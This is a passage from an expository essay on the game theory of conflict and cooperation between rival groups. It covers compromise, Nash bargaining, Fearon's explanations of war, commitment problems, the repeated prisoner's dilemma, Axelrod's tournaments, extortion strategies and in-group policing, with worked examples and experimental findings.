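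In Fearon's example, no settlement leaves both sides better off than fighting if the fighting itself does no harm. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes two groups that would both gain from a settlement even then. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems. Animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Tomasik imagines them racing to build an artificial intelligence that will give the winner control of the future. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so its expected value is 50.

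But the ecologists care more about species diversity and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least and keeping some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as winning. Each side would then be certain of 60 percent of the value of winning, instead of an expected 50 percent. As in Victoria and Paul's trade, each side concedes what it cares about less, but here both concessions are part of the same dispute.

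Tomasik illustrates the best available compromises with the curve y = 100 − x²/100, where x is the value to the welfarists and y the value to the ecologists. The ecologists lose little from the first concessions. Raising x from 0 to 10 lowers y by 1, while raising x from 90 to 100 lowers y by 19.

If the two aims exclude each other completely, the curve becomes a straight line. Suppose one group wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and each values what it gets in proportion to the quantity. The paperclip group then values a guaranteed two-thirds of the world's metal the same as a two-thirds chance of getting all of it. If no resources are lost in fighting, neither group has anything to gain from a settlement.

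### Why power sets the shares

The curve contains many compromises that both sides prefer to fighting, and the two sides will disagree about which to choose. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed picking the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. He derived this rule from a few conditions, including that the compromise should leave no mutual gain unused and that it shouldn't depend on the units in which either side measures its values. Like the prisoner's dilemma, the rule therefore needs no common scale for the two sides' values.

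Suppose the welfarists have only a 20 percent chance of winning. The disagreement point is then (20, 80), and the Nash solution maximises (x − 20)(y − 80). Substituting the curve for y gives (x − 20)(20 − x²/100). This is largest when 3x² − 40x − 2,000 = 0, so x is about 33 and y about 89. Compared with fighting, the welfarists gain about 13 points and the ecologists about 9.

The same calculation for other balances of power gives these results:

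| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists' value if they fight | Ecologists' value if they fight | Welfarists' value in the compromise | Ecologists' value in the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 33 | 89 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 61 | 63 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 85 | 28 |

The available compromises are the same in every row, but the outcome changes because a side that is likely to win can expect more from fighting. An equal compromise would give each side about 62, but ecologists who can expect 80 from fighting won't accept it. Tomasik admits that this offends common ideas of fairness and democracy, but he sees no way around it.

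Bargaining power depends on more than the chance of winning. In Fearon's example, the Nash solution gives A a share of 0.625, slightly more than its 0.6 chance of victory, because B would lose more than A from fighting. A side can also gain bargaining power by having something extra to offer. Tomasik imagines a staple designed with room for a paperclip inside. The staple group could then demand more than its one-third of the metal and offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return.

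### Half for certain, or a coin toss for everything

Whether a group likes a settlement also depends on how much it values additional resources. Many aims have diminishing returns, so each additional unit of a resource adds less value than the one before. A group with such an aim dislikes gambling over resources, because the second half of them is worth less to it than the first.

Suppose a group values a share s of the prize at s raised to the power r. The whole prize is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, so a fair coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 whatever r is. The value of half the prize for certain depends on r:

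| r | Returns | Value of half for certain | Value of the coin toss | Certain share worth as much as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | diminishing | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | increasing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

Suppose a group with r = 0.5 and a rival with constant returns have equal chances of winning a fight. Both prefer any division that gives the group between 25 and 50 percent of the prize, even if fighting wastes nothing. The Nash solution gives the group about 37 percent, which is worth 0.61 to it, compared with 0.5 for fighting. The group gets less than an equal share because it dislikes gambling.

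Tomasik thinks many people's aims have strongly diminishing returns. Someone who wants one immortal copy of herself, or who wants the human race to survive, can get almost everything she wants from a tiny guaranteed share of the universe's resources. Increasing returns are probably rarer. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and who would therefore rather gamble on getting all the matter than accept half. Fearon compares leaders with a taste for such gambles to compulsive gamblers, who would sooner or later lose the state, and suggests Hitler as a possible example.

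In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to the far future. If most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine, because one galaxy is enough for the majority. Groups can also share the same resources, like the two galaxy owners who wanted pleasure and freedom.

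MacAskill and Moorhouse are much less hopeful about two groups that each value resources in proportion to their quantity, however distant in space or time. Each group wants every galaxy put to the use it considers best. That use is probably very specific, so combining the two groups' preferred uses would serve both badly. Similar aims can make compromise harder. Two people who both care most about worship, but who worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

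They also expect such aims to become more common as people grow richer, because rich people will already have satisfied their cheaper wants. If they are right, future groups may gain less from trade than the galaxy example suggests, even before we count the losses from threats. But these groups would still have Fearon's reason to settle, which is to avoid the destruction of a fight. This reason applies even to two groups with completely opposed aims and constant returns, and it is stronger the more destructive the fight would be.

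### Hiding one's strength

Tomasik wonders why even animals fight. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and both avoid injury. One possible answer is that each seal thinks it will win. In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100 and a fight costs each of them $20. If both know their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and many divisions would give both more. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both.

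Fearon considers this explanation incomplete. Two rational sides with the same information should agree on the odds, so if they disagree, they must know different things. They could compare what they know and settle, but each side gets better terms if it looks stronger or more determined than it is, so neither can believe what the other says.

This can lead to a fight even when both sides agree about who would win. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of victory and fighting costs A 0.1. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, only B knows which, and A can make one demand. If A demands just under 0.65, B will accept in either case. If A demands just under 0.85, B will accept only if its cost is high. The higher demand gives A about 0.85 half the time and a fight worth 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.675. A therefore does better with the higher demand, even though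 it brings a 50 percent chance of a fight that both sides would rather avoid. If fighting cost A 0.2, the higher demand would be worth only 0.625, and A would make the lower demand.

B can't prevent this by announcing that fighting would do it little harm, because it would say so even if it were false. To be believed, B must do something it would be reluctant to do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops. Fearon points out that such steps carry their own risk of war.

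He finds this problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such statements little weight. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at even. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't easily share this knowledge. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's plan of attack might have ruined it.

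Fearon also mentions evidence against part of his account. If leaders often had private information about military strength, they should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that their chances were worse than they had thought. He knows of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their opinion of an opponent's willingness to fight.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information is a particularly poor explanation of long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side should have a good idea of what the other can do. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell also discusses Britain's decision to fight in 1939. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war once they were more confident that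 he wanted more than they were willing to give.

### Prizes that cannot be split

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon notes that the two candidates could in theory have alternated, but nobody would have accepted that. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. Most disputes have several parts, and the sides can usually pay each other or draw lots, unless they regard the prize as sacred. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

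Powell goes further and argues that an indivisible prize never rules out a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. A fight is like a lottery with an entry fee, so both sides would do better with the same lottery and no fee. In Fearon's model, with the numbers used above, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. A free draw that gives A a 60 percent chance of the whole prize is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The same argument applies to groups with increasing returns, which would rather gamble than divide the prize but can gamble without fighting.

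If B loses the draw, it has nothing, but it could still expect 0.25 from a fight. A knows this, so it has little reason to agree to the draw unless somebody can make the loser accept the result. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, a failure to agree because one side could not be held to its promise later. Ord's coin toss had the same weakness, because the loser could go off and work alone.

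In the experiments described in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, participants often abided by the outcome of a non-binding procedure, even though they could ignore it and start a conflict.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

Commitment problems are most serious when the balance of power is changing. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both. A would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year. Each side loses 0.1 from a fight in either year.

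If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the most B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year a fight would be worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, so B will offer only 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A fights now.

Both sides would do better if B could bind itself to give A 0.4 next year. A would receive 1.4 and B 0.6, instead of the 1.3 and 0.5 they can expect from fighting now. B would gladly make that promise this year, but next year it will have no reason to give A more than 0.2, and A can see this in advance. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears a later attack.

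The example assumes that B dictates the terms next year. If A could dictate them, it could demand 0.4, because B would expect only 0.6 from a fight. Peace would then be worth up to 1.4 to A, so A would have no reason to attack. A larger shift causes a fight no matter who sets the terms. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, A could expect 1.5 from fighting now but at most 1.3 from peace.

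Powell proves a general version of this result. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. In the larger shift, B's expected payoff from a fight rises by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2.

Fearon shows that the same condition explains why a first-strike advantage is dangerous. A side that waits gives its opponent that advantage, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Suppose A, which wins 60 percent of the time in an even fight, wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. With war losses of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, A will hold back only if its share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.6. So no division keeps the peace, although both sides would prefer many divisions to a war. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers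 who would both rather live in peace than fight but can't trust each other not to shoot first. He adds that the prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

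In his advice to small movements, Tomasik says he wouldn't accept a poor compromise on wild animals now, because he expects concern for them to grow. The founders of a promising company may refuse an early offer for the same reason. But rivals who expect the same growth have a reason to act against the movement while it is weak, so it may be safer if it can give them some guarantee.

Promises alone are not enough for this, but the rising side can sometimes give away part of its new strength. In an old practice of European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too. Fearon interprets this as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack. Tomasik similarly suggests that a civilisation spread over many galaxies could keep a balance of factions in every galaxy, so that each faction can defend its share of the bargain. Forethought is more hopeful about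 promises, because very advanced AI might make it possible to write contracts that nobody can break.

Even a lasting peace may be expensive, because both sides have to stay armed. Powell notes that most models of war leave out this expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that, if the United States had to deter the Soviet Union indefinitely, the cost might drive it to war or to "some form of dictatorial government." Fighting now can look better than paying for an endless stand-off, even if the balance of power is steady.

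### What happens in experiments

Researchers can't tell from historical cases how much each of these causes matters, because private information and shifting power often occur together, as they did in 1914. Predicting wars is no easier, since according to *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Several researchers have therefore turned to laboratory games, where they can change one condition at a time.

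In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) tested the effects of private information and the commitment problem separately. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. This supports Powell's emphasis on commitment, but it doesn't show how much harm private information does when the balance of power is steady.

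People also seem to respond to the size of the shift and the cost of fighting roughly as the theory predicts. In two experiments in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), participants rejected offers when they expected their opponent to become more powerful. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars, as long as the rising side made a large enough first offer.

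*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested a less obvious prediction of Fearon's model. A declining side that expects many more rounds of bargaining will spend more of them in a weak position, so it should be more willing to fight at the start. Tingley paired 72 students anonymously. One player in each pair proposed how to divide a dollar. If the responder rejected the offer, a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one, and each paid 20 cents. The responder's chance of winning the lottery was 70 percent in the first round and 30 percent from then on. Each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another for half the students, and a 30 percent chance for the other half.

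The model predicts that responders facing the longer future will reject every first offer, and that those facing the shorter future will accept an offer of 73 cents. Once the students had some experience with the game, responders rejected 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. A gap this large would arise by chance about 8 times in 100. Among offers of at least half the dollar, the rejection rates were 61 and 45 percent, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

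The difference is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the model implies. Some of the rejections in the short games fit the model, because proposers there offered only 63 cents on average, 10 cents less than responders should have held out for. But in the long games, more than a third of responders took a deal that, according to the model, left them worse off than fighting. Still, a longer future made these players fight more often, the opposite of its usual effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

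## Helping in order to be helped back

In *Of the obligation of promises*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Whoever helps first must rely on the other's gratitude to get help the next day, so neither will go first and both lose their harvests.

Hume thought gratitude was a "slender security" in general, and weaker still when the helper had acted only for his own advantage. He still believed selfish people could learn to help each other. A farmer who has received help will return it if he wants help again next year. His neighbour then has a reason to help first, provided there will be more harvests and the farmer would lose more from a quarrel than from a day's work.

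### How likely the next meeting must be

Suppose that after each round of a prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that both follow a rule called Grim: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. No punishment is harsher, so if Grim can't deter defection, a milder rule can't either.

The players can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in all, counting the present one. A player who keeps cooperating therefore expects R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T now and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

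δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At the fair, T is 20, R is 10 and P is 7.5, so the threshold is 10/12.5, or 0.8. The clubs must expect at least five fairs together. If they also care less about next year's sign-ups than this year's, they need a higher chance of meeting again.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the clubs dislike each other's success. If each club values an outcome at its own sign-ups minus w times its rival's, then T is 25 − 10w, R is 20(1 − w), P is 15(1 − w), and the threshold becomes (5 + 10w)/(10 + 5w).

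| Hostility (w) | Gain from defecting once | Loss at each later fair | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Expected number of fairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 | no limit |

Hostility makes defection more tempting and its punishment weaker, so reciprocity can fail well below w = 1, where the game becomes zero-sum. With a 90 percent chance of another fair, reciprocity fails once w rises above about 0.73, even though both clubs would still prefer joint organising to two booths. Cooperation fails even if only one club is that hostile.

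Punishments don't have to last for ever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other side did in the round before. A club that defects against it can restore cooperation only by organising alone for a year, which leaves it with −2.5 points instead of 10. Losing those 12.5 points deters a club from defecting to gain an extra 10 as long as δ is at least 0.8, the same threshold as for Grim. If the clubs instead punished a defection by both tending their booths for a fixed number of years, the defector would lose only 2.5 points a year, so the punishment would have to last at least five years.

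### Why cooperation may still not happen

In a repeated game, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing its strategy alone. According to the folk theorem of game theory, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. Each club can guarantee itself 7.5 by tending its booth, so sufficiently patient clubs can average 10 each in equilibrium.

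Many other outcomes are possible. The Vi club might skip the organising at every tenth fair, which would give it an average of 11 and the Emacs club 8.75. The clubs might also tend their own booths for ever, since neither gains by organising if it expects the other never to. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can last, but gives no reason to expect it.

Which outcome they reach depends partly on what each club expects of the other. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the Emacs club thinks that the Vi club will either follow Grim or always tend its booth. Compared with always tending its own booth, the Emacs club expects following Grim to gain it 12.5 points over the whole relationship if Vi also follows Grim, and to lose it 10 if Vi always tends its booth. It should take the risk only if it thinks Vi is at least 44 percent likely to reciprocate. If the clubs were indifferent to each other, 11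 percent would be enough. So hostile groups need more trust as well as a longer future, and they probably have less trust.

### What people do in the laboratory

The best evidence on how people behave in such games comes from *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), which pools data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Some people played single rounds, but most played matches in which they knew the chance of another round with the same partner. After each match, they started again with someone else, so they could learn from experience. About two-thirds of the choices come from papers co-written by Dal Bó or Fréchette, but the main results hold without those papers.

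The table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a match. In the last row, cooperating is the better choice even for someone who thinks the partner is equally likely to always defect or to follow Grim.

| Condition | 1st match | 7th match | 15th match |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below the threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| δ at or above the threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation pays at even odds | 54% | 56% | 63% |

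Most people learn to defect below the threshold, and only about half cooperate above it, though results vary widely from one game to another. Two games had the same δ of 0.875, but at the start of the seventh match 86 percent of players cooperated in one and about a third in the other. In the less cooperative game, a player who cooperated while the other defected lost much more.

The prospect of future rounds increases cooperation much more once people have experience with the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the probability of another round (δ) from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first match, but from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. This may explain why early studies, in which people played one match per set of conditions, found little benefit from repetition. People also learn from their partners, and are 12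 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if the previous one began by cooperating.

In the fair example, the game between two indifferent clubs has payoffs in the same proportions as one game in the pooled data, in which δ was 0.9 and 70 percent of players cooperated at the start of the seventh match. In another game with the same δ, the temptation to defect was about what the clubs would face if w were one third. Only 30 percent cooperated, even though δ was well above the threshold of 0.72. Real enemies might cooperate less, because the players were strangers with no quarrel and the comparison therefore captures how hostility changes the payoffs but not how it affects trust.

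People in these games seem to cooperate mainly for instrumental reasons. In one study that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Players who gave more money away in a separate task were no more likely to cooperate in games where δ was above the threshold. In another study, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it wasn't. Players defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner had. So an agent can cooperate with partners it has no sympathy for, but it shouldn't count on their gratitude once the relationship is over.

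### When both sides know the last round

If both clubs know that the fifth fair will be the last, neither has a reason to organise it. Their choices at the fourth fair then can't affect what happens at the fifth, so they have no reason to organise the fourth either. The same argument applies to every earlier fair, back to the first. In theory, a known end date prevents any cooperation, however distant the date is.

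People don't reason all the way back from the last round to the first. In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, many cooperate at the start, but cooperation falls close to zero in the last round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared fixed and random endings and found more cooperation when the ending was random, even though the expected length was the same. A later study of contributions to a shared fund found no such difference overall, although contributions fell more sharply towards a fixed end.

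Rival groups should therefore avoid setting an end date for their dealings if they can. If they can't, the side due to benefit last takes the greater risk.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategy does best in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the game to submit computer programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0.

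Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in Axelrod's first tournament, and it won. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 each player gets when both always cooperate. Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament, with 63 programs and matches of uncertain length. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, and being easy for other players to understand.

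Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, argue that this success depended on how Axelrod designed the tournaments. They point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it would have come last if Axelrod had counted wins instead of points. Points are the better measure for instrumental cooperation. The Emacs club's payoffs already include its dislike of Vi's success, so it has no further reason to finish ahead.

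Their other result is more damaging to tit-for-tat. They divided the first tournament's 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, while two other programs won 30 and 25 percent. But the eight programs that never defected first together won 99.7 percent, so Axelrod's advice not to defect first holds up much better in this test than tit-for-tat does.

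Tit-for-tat has done worse in larger tournaments. It never won in the 50,000 repetitions of a 176-strategy tournament reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, and no strategy did well in every type of tournament. In tournaments like Axelrod's first, 10 of the 15 best strategies were programs that researchers had trained against many opponents. Two of the other five were given the number of rounds and defected in the last two.

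Glynatsi and colleagues still advise players not to defect first in long games without errors, and to retaliate when the other side defects. But they reject Axelrod's warning against being clever and recommend being "a little bit envious". In earlier work, the trained programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. The winners also tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. A group surrounded by defectors should therefore cooperate less than one whose neighbours usually return favours.

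### Mistakes and forgiveness

Strategies that retaliate at once do badly when players make mistakes. Suppose both clubs follow tit-for-tat and the Emacs club fails to organise one year because its volunteers are ill. The next year, the Vi club retaliates while the Emacs club goes back to organising. The year after that, the Emacs club retaliates, and they keep taking turns retaliating until somebody makes another mistake. If mistakes keep happening at random, two tit-for-tat players do no better in the long run than two players who toss coins, however rare the mistakes are. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get without mistakes. Under Grim, a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

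One solution is to forgive some defections, but a club that forgives too many invites exploitation. Suppose the Emacs club still organises after a fraction q of the Vi club's defections. If the Vi club always tends its booth, it averages 20q + 7.5(1 − q). Cooperating would get it 10, which is more only if q is below 0.2, even if the clubs are certain to keep meeting. Two indifferent clubs could forgive up to half of all defections. So hostile groups can safely forgive less, though they may be the most likely to misread each other.

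People become more forgiving when they know that mistakes happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which a player's choice usually had a one in eight chance of being reversed. Most players either waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, or retaliated and later returned to cooperating. These strategies accounted for about 74 percent of play, compared with 47 percent when there were no errors. Players cooperated about as often as Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect without errors, or more often. In other experiments, where players saw only a rough signal of what their partner had done, many began by cooperating but found it hard to continue cooperating.

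The computer tournaments give weaker support for forgiveness. Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies which often cooperated after a betrayal tended to finish lower, with or without errors. But when errors were possible, forgiveness lowered a strategy's rank only about a fifth as much as it did without them.

### Extortion

The folk theorem allows unequal arrangements, such as the one where the Vi club skips every tenth fair. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can impose such an arrangement without any agreement, using a strategy that depends only on the previous round.

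In their example, which uses Axelrod's payoffs, joint defection gives each player 1 point a round, and one player ensures that her gain above that is three times her opponent's. She cooperates with probability 11/13 after joint cooperation, 1/2 after she cooperated and he defected, 7/26 after she defected and he cooperated, and 0 after joint defection. Her opponent can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much. If he always cooperates, he averages about 1.91 points a round and she averages about 3.73. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, but it keeps the two players' gains equal.

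An opponent who adjusts his play only to raise his own score will end up cooperating fully with the extortioner. One who realises that she can change her strategy may refuse, in the hope of better terms. Always defecting lowers his score by 0.91 points a round and hers by 2.73. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing won't get him better terms.

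Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, replied that extortion can't take over a population. Two extortioners who meet soon stop cooperating and get only 1 point a round. A related strategy, which fixes its opponent's score, has a similar weakness. Against win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and otherwise switches, it scores about 2.45 to its opponent's 2. But win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 with each other, so they multiply faster and drive the exploiters out. Extortioners could last longer if they recognised and spared each other, but Adami and Hintze expect other players to evolve ways to defeat the recognition. Their reply is about which strategies spread through a population, so it is of little help to someone who faces an extortioner now.

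In experiments, people often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players, because people withheld cooperation from them even though this lowered their own earnings.

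*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result in longer games where people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more points than mutual cooperation would have given them. One likely reason is that people saw no point in punishing a program that wouldn't change its strategy, as Press and Dyson would predict. The length of the games may also have mattered, since it gave people more time to learn that defecting lowered their own scores.

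People try extortion too. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that participants succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of an equilibrium. In other games, attempts to extort ended cooperation.

Extortion works better for a player who has other options. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner. Thirteen of the 29 players in this stronger position became extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the rest and 16.1 for the extortioners' weaker partners. A group's share depends on how well it could do without the other side, as it does when dividing a disputed prize.

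A player who values being ahead is also harder to punish into cooperating. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion persisted despite punishment when players earned a bonus for outdoing their partner. A group that hates its rival gets a similar bonus because it values outdoing that rival.

### Favours that go unnoticed

Reciprocity also requires each side to recognise what the other has done for it. The Emacs club gives up 10 points by organising and the Vi club gains 12.5, a ratio of 0.8, which is the threshold again. If the Vi club follows tit-for-tat but notices only a fraction r of the help it receives, the Emacs club should organise only if r × δ is at least 0.8. If δ is 0.95, the Vi club must notice at least 84 percent of the help. Between indifferent clubs, 53 percent would be enough.

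The Vi club may also notice the help but misunderstand the motive. Tomasik points out in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that people may think you are helping because you believe in their cause, and so see nothing to repay. He adds that a favour from a business partner is usually easy to recognise, but a change in a large organisation's policy might have happened anyway, and its effects may be hard to measure. For small favours, negotiating and checking can take more effort than the exchange is worth.

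Tomasik recommends starting with a cooperative gesture, because a group that expects the other side to defect may provoke it into defecting. He suggests stopping when the other side gives nothing back, and his example is President Obama's concessions to Republicans, which he thinks repeatedly brought nothing in return.

Hume thought people had invented promises partly to prevent such misunderstandings. Someone who says "I promise" makes clear that he is offering an exchange, and accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails to deliver. The Emacs club could likewise tell the Vi club that it will organise this year if Vi helps next year. The Vi club might be less grateful than if Emacs had seemed to act out of kindness, but it would know what Emacs expected in return.

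## When the parties are groups and not individuals

The Emacs club can promise to organise next year's fair, but its members decide whether to keep the promise. Some may stay at home, and one who hates Vi may tear down the Vi club's posters. The Vi club then has to work out whether the damage came from a lone vandal, a faction or the Emacs club as a whole. If it retaliates, most of the people who suffer will have done nothing wrong.

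A large group will struggle to keep a clean record even if each member rarely offends. Suppose each member has a one in a thousand chance of attacking or cheating an outsider in a given year. A group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of at least one offence that year, and a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. If outsiders treated every offence as a defection by the whole group, the larger group would have only about a one in seven chance of going two years without a quarrel.

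### Retaliating against everyone, or leaving each group to punish its own

In 1996, James Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin published a model of how ethnic groups manage to live side by side. People from two groups repeatedly meet in pairs, sometimes within their own group and sometimes across groups, and play a prisoner's dilemma, such as a sale in which either person can cheat. They can find out how members of their own group have behaved. They can tell that a stranger belongs to the other group, but not which member he is or what he has done. A trader who cheats an outsider therefore has no reason to fear that his victim's friends will recognise him.

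Fearon and Laitin found two main ways to sustain cooperation between groups. In what they call a spiral equilibrium, members of both groups cooperate with each other at first. If a member of group A cheats a member of group B, all of B's members stop cooperating with all of A's. A's members expect this and stop cooperating too, while dealings within each group go on as before. Fear of such a breakdown deters cheating, so the two groups can look friendly for years.

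In the other equilibrium, in-group policing, B's members ignore the offence and go on trading with A, while A's own members find the offender and punish him, for instance by refusing to deal fairly with him for a time. Even without goodwill towards A, B's members would only lose by retaliating, because they expect the offender to be punished and everyone else in A to keep cooperating. A's members go along with the punishment because anyone who shields an offender risks losing his own good standing.

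An offender loses future dealings with outsiders under a spiral, and future dealings with his own group under policing. Which threat is stronger depends on how much the groups mix. The table uses a simplified version of the model, in which punishment lasts forever and the gain from cheating once equals the loss from missing one exchange. If m is the share of a person's dealings that are with outsiders, a spiral deters cheating when the chance of another round, δ, is at least 1/(1 + m), and policing deters it when δ is at least 1/(2 − m).

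| Share of dealings with outsiders | Lowest δ under a spiral | Lowest δ under policing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Groups that rarely meet have little to lose if cooperation breaks down, so they need policing. People who deal mostly with outsiders can ignore their own group's disapproval.

Hostility favours policing as well. If a quarter of dealings are with outsiders, and people feel about them as the Emacs club feels about Vi, with w at one half, the threshold rises to 0.94 for a spiral and 0.73 for policing. Hostility makes cheating an outsider more tempting in both cases, but it weakens only the spiral's punishment. Under policing, cheaters lose the cooperation of their own group, which they value as much as before.

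### What each arrangement needs, and how it fails

A spiral requires only that people hear of an offence and know which group the offender came from, so a false rumour or a private quarrel can set one off. In June 1989, riots in the Fergana valley of Soviet Uzbekistan killed about a hundred people, and a Soviet official blamed a quarrel in a market over the price of strawberries. The threat of a spiral also becomes a weaker deterrent once people expect the peace to end. A man who expects someone else in his group to break it next month loses only a month of cooperation by breaking it today.

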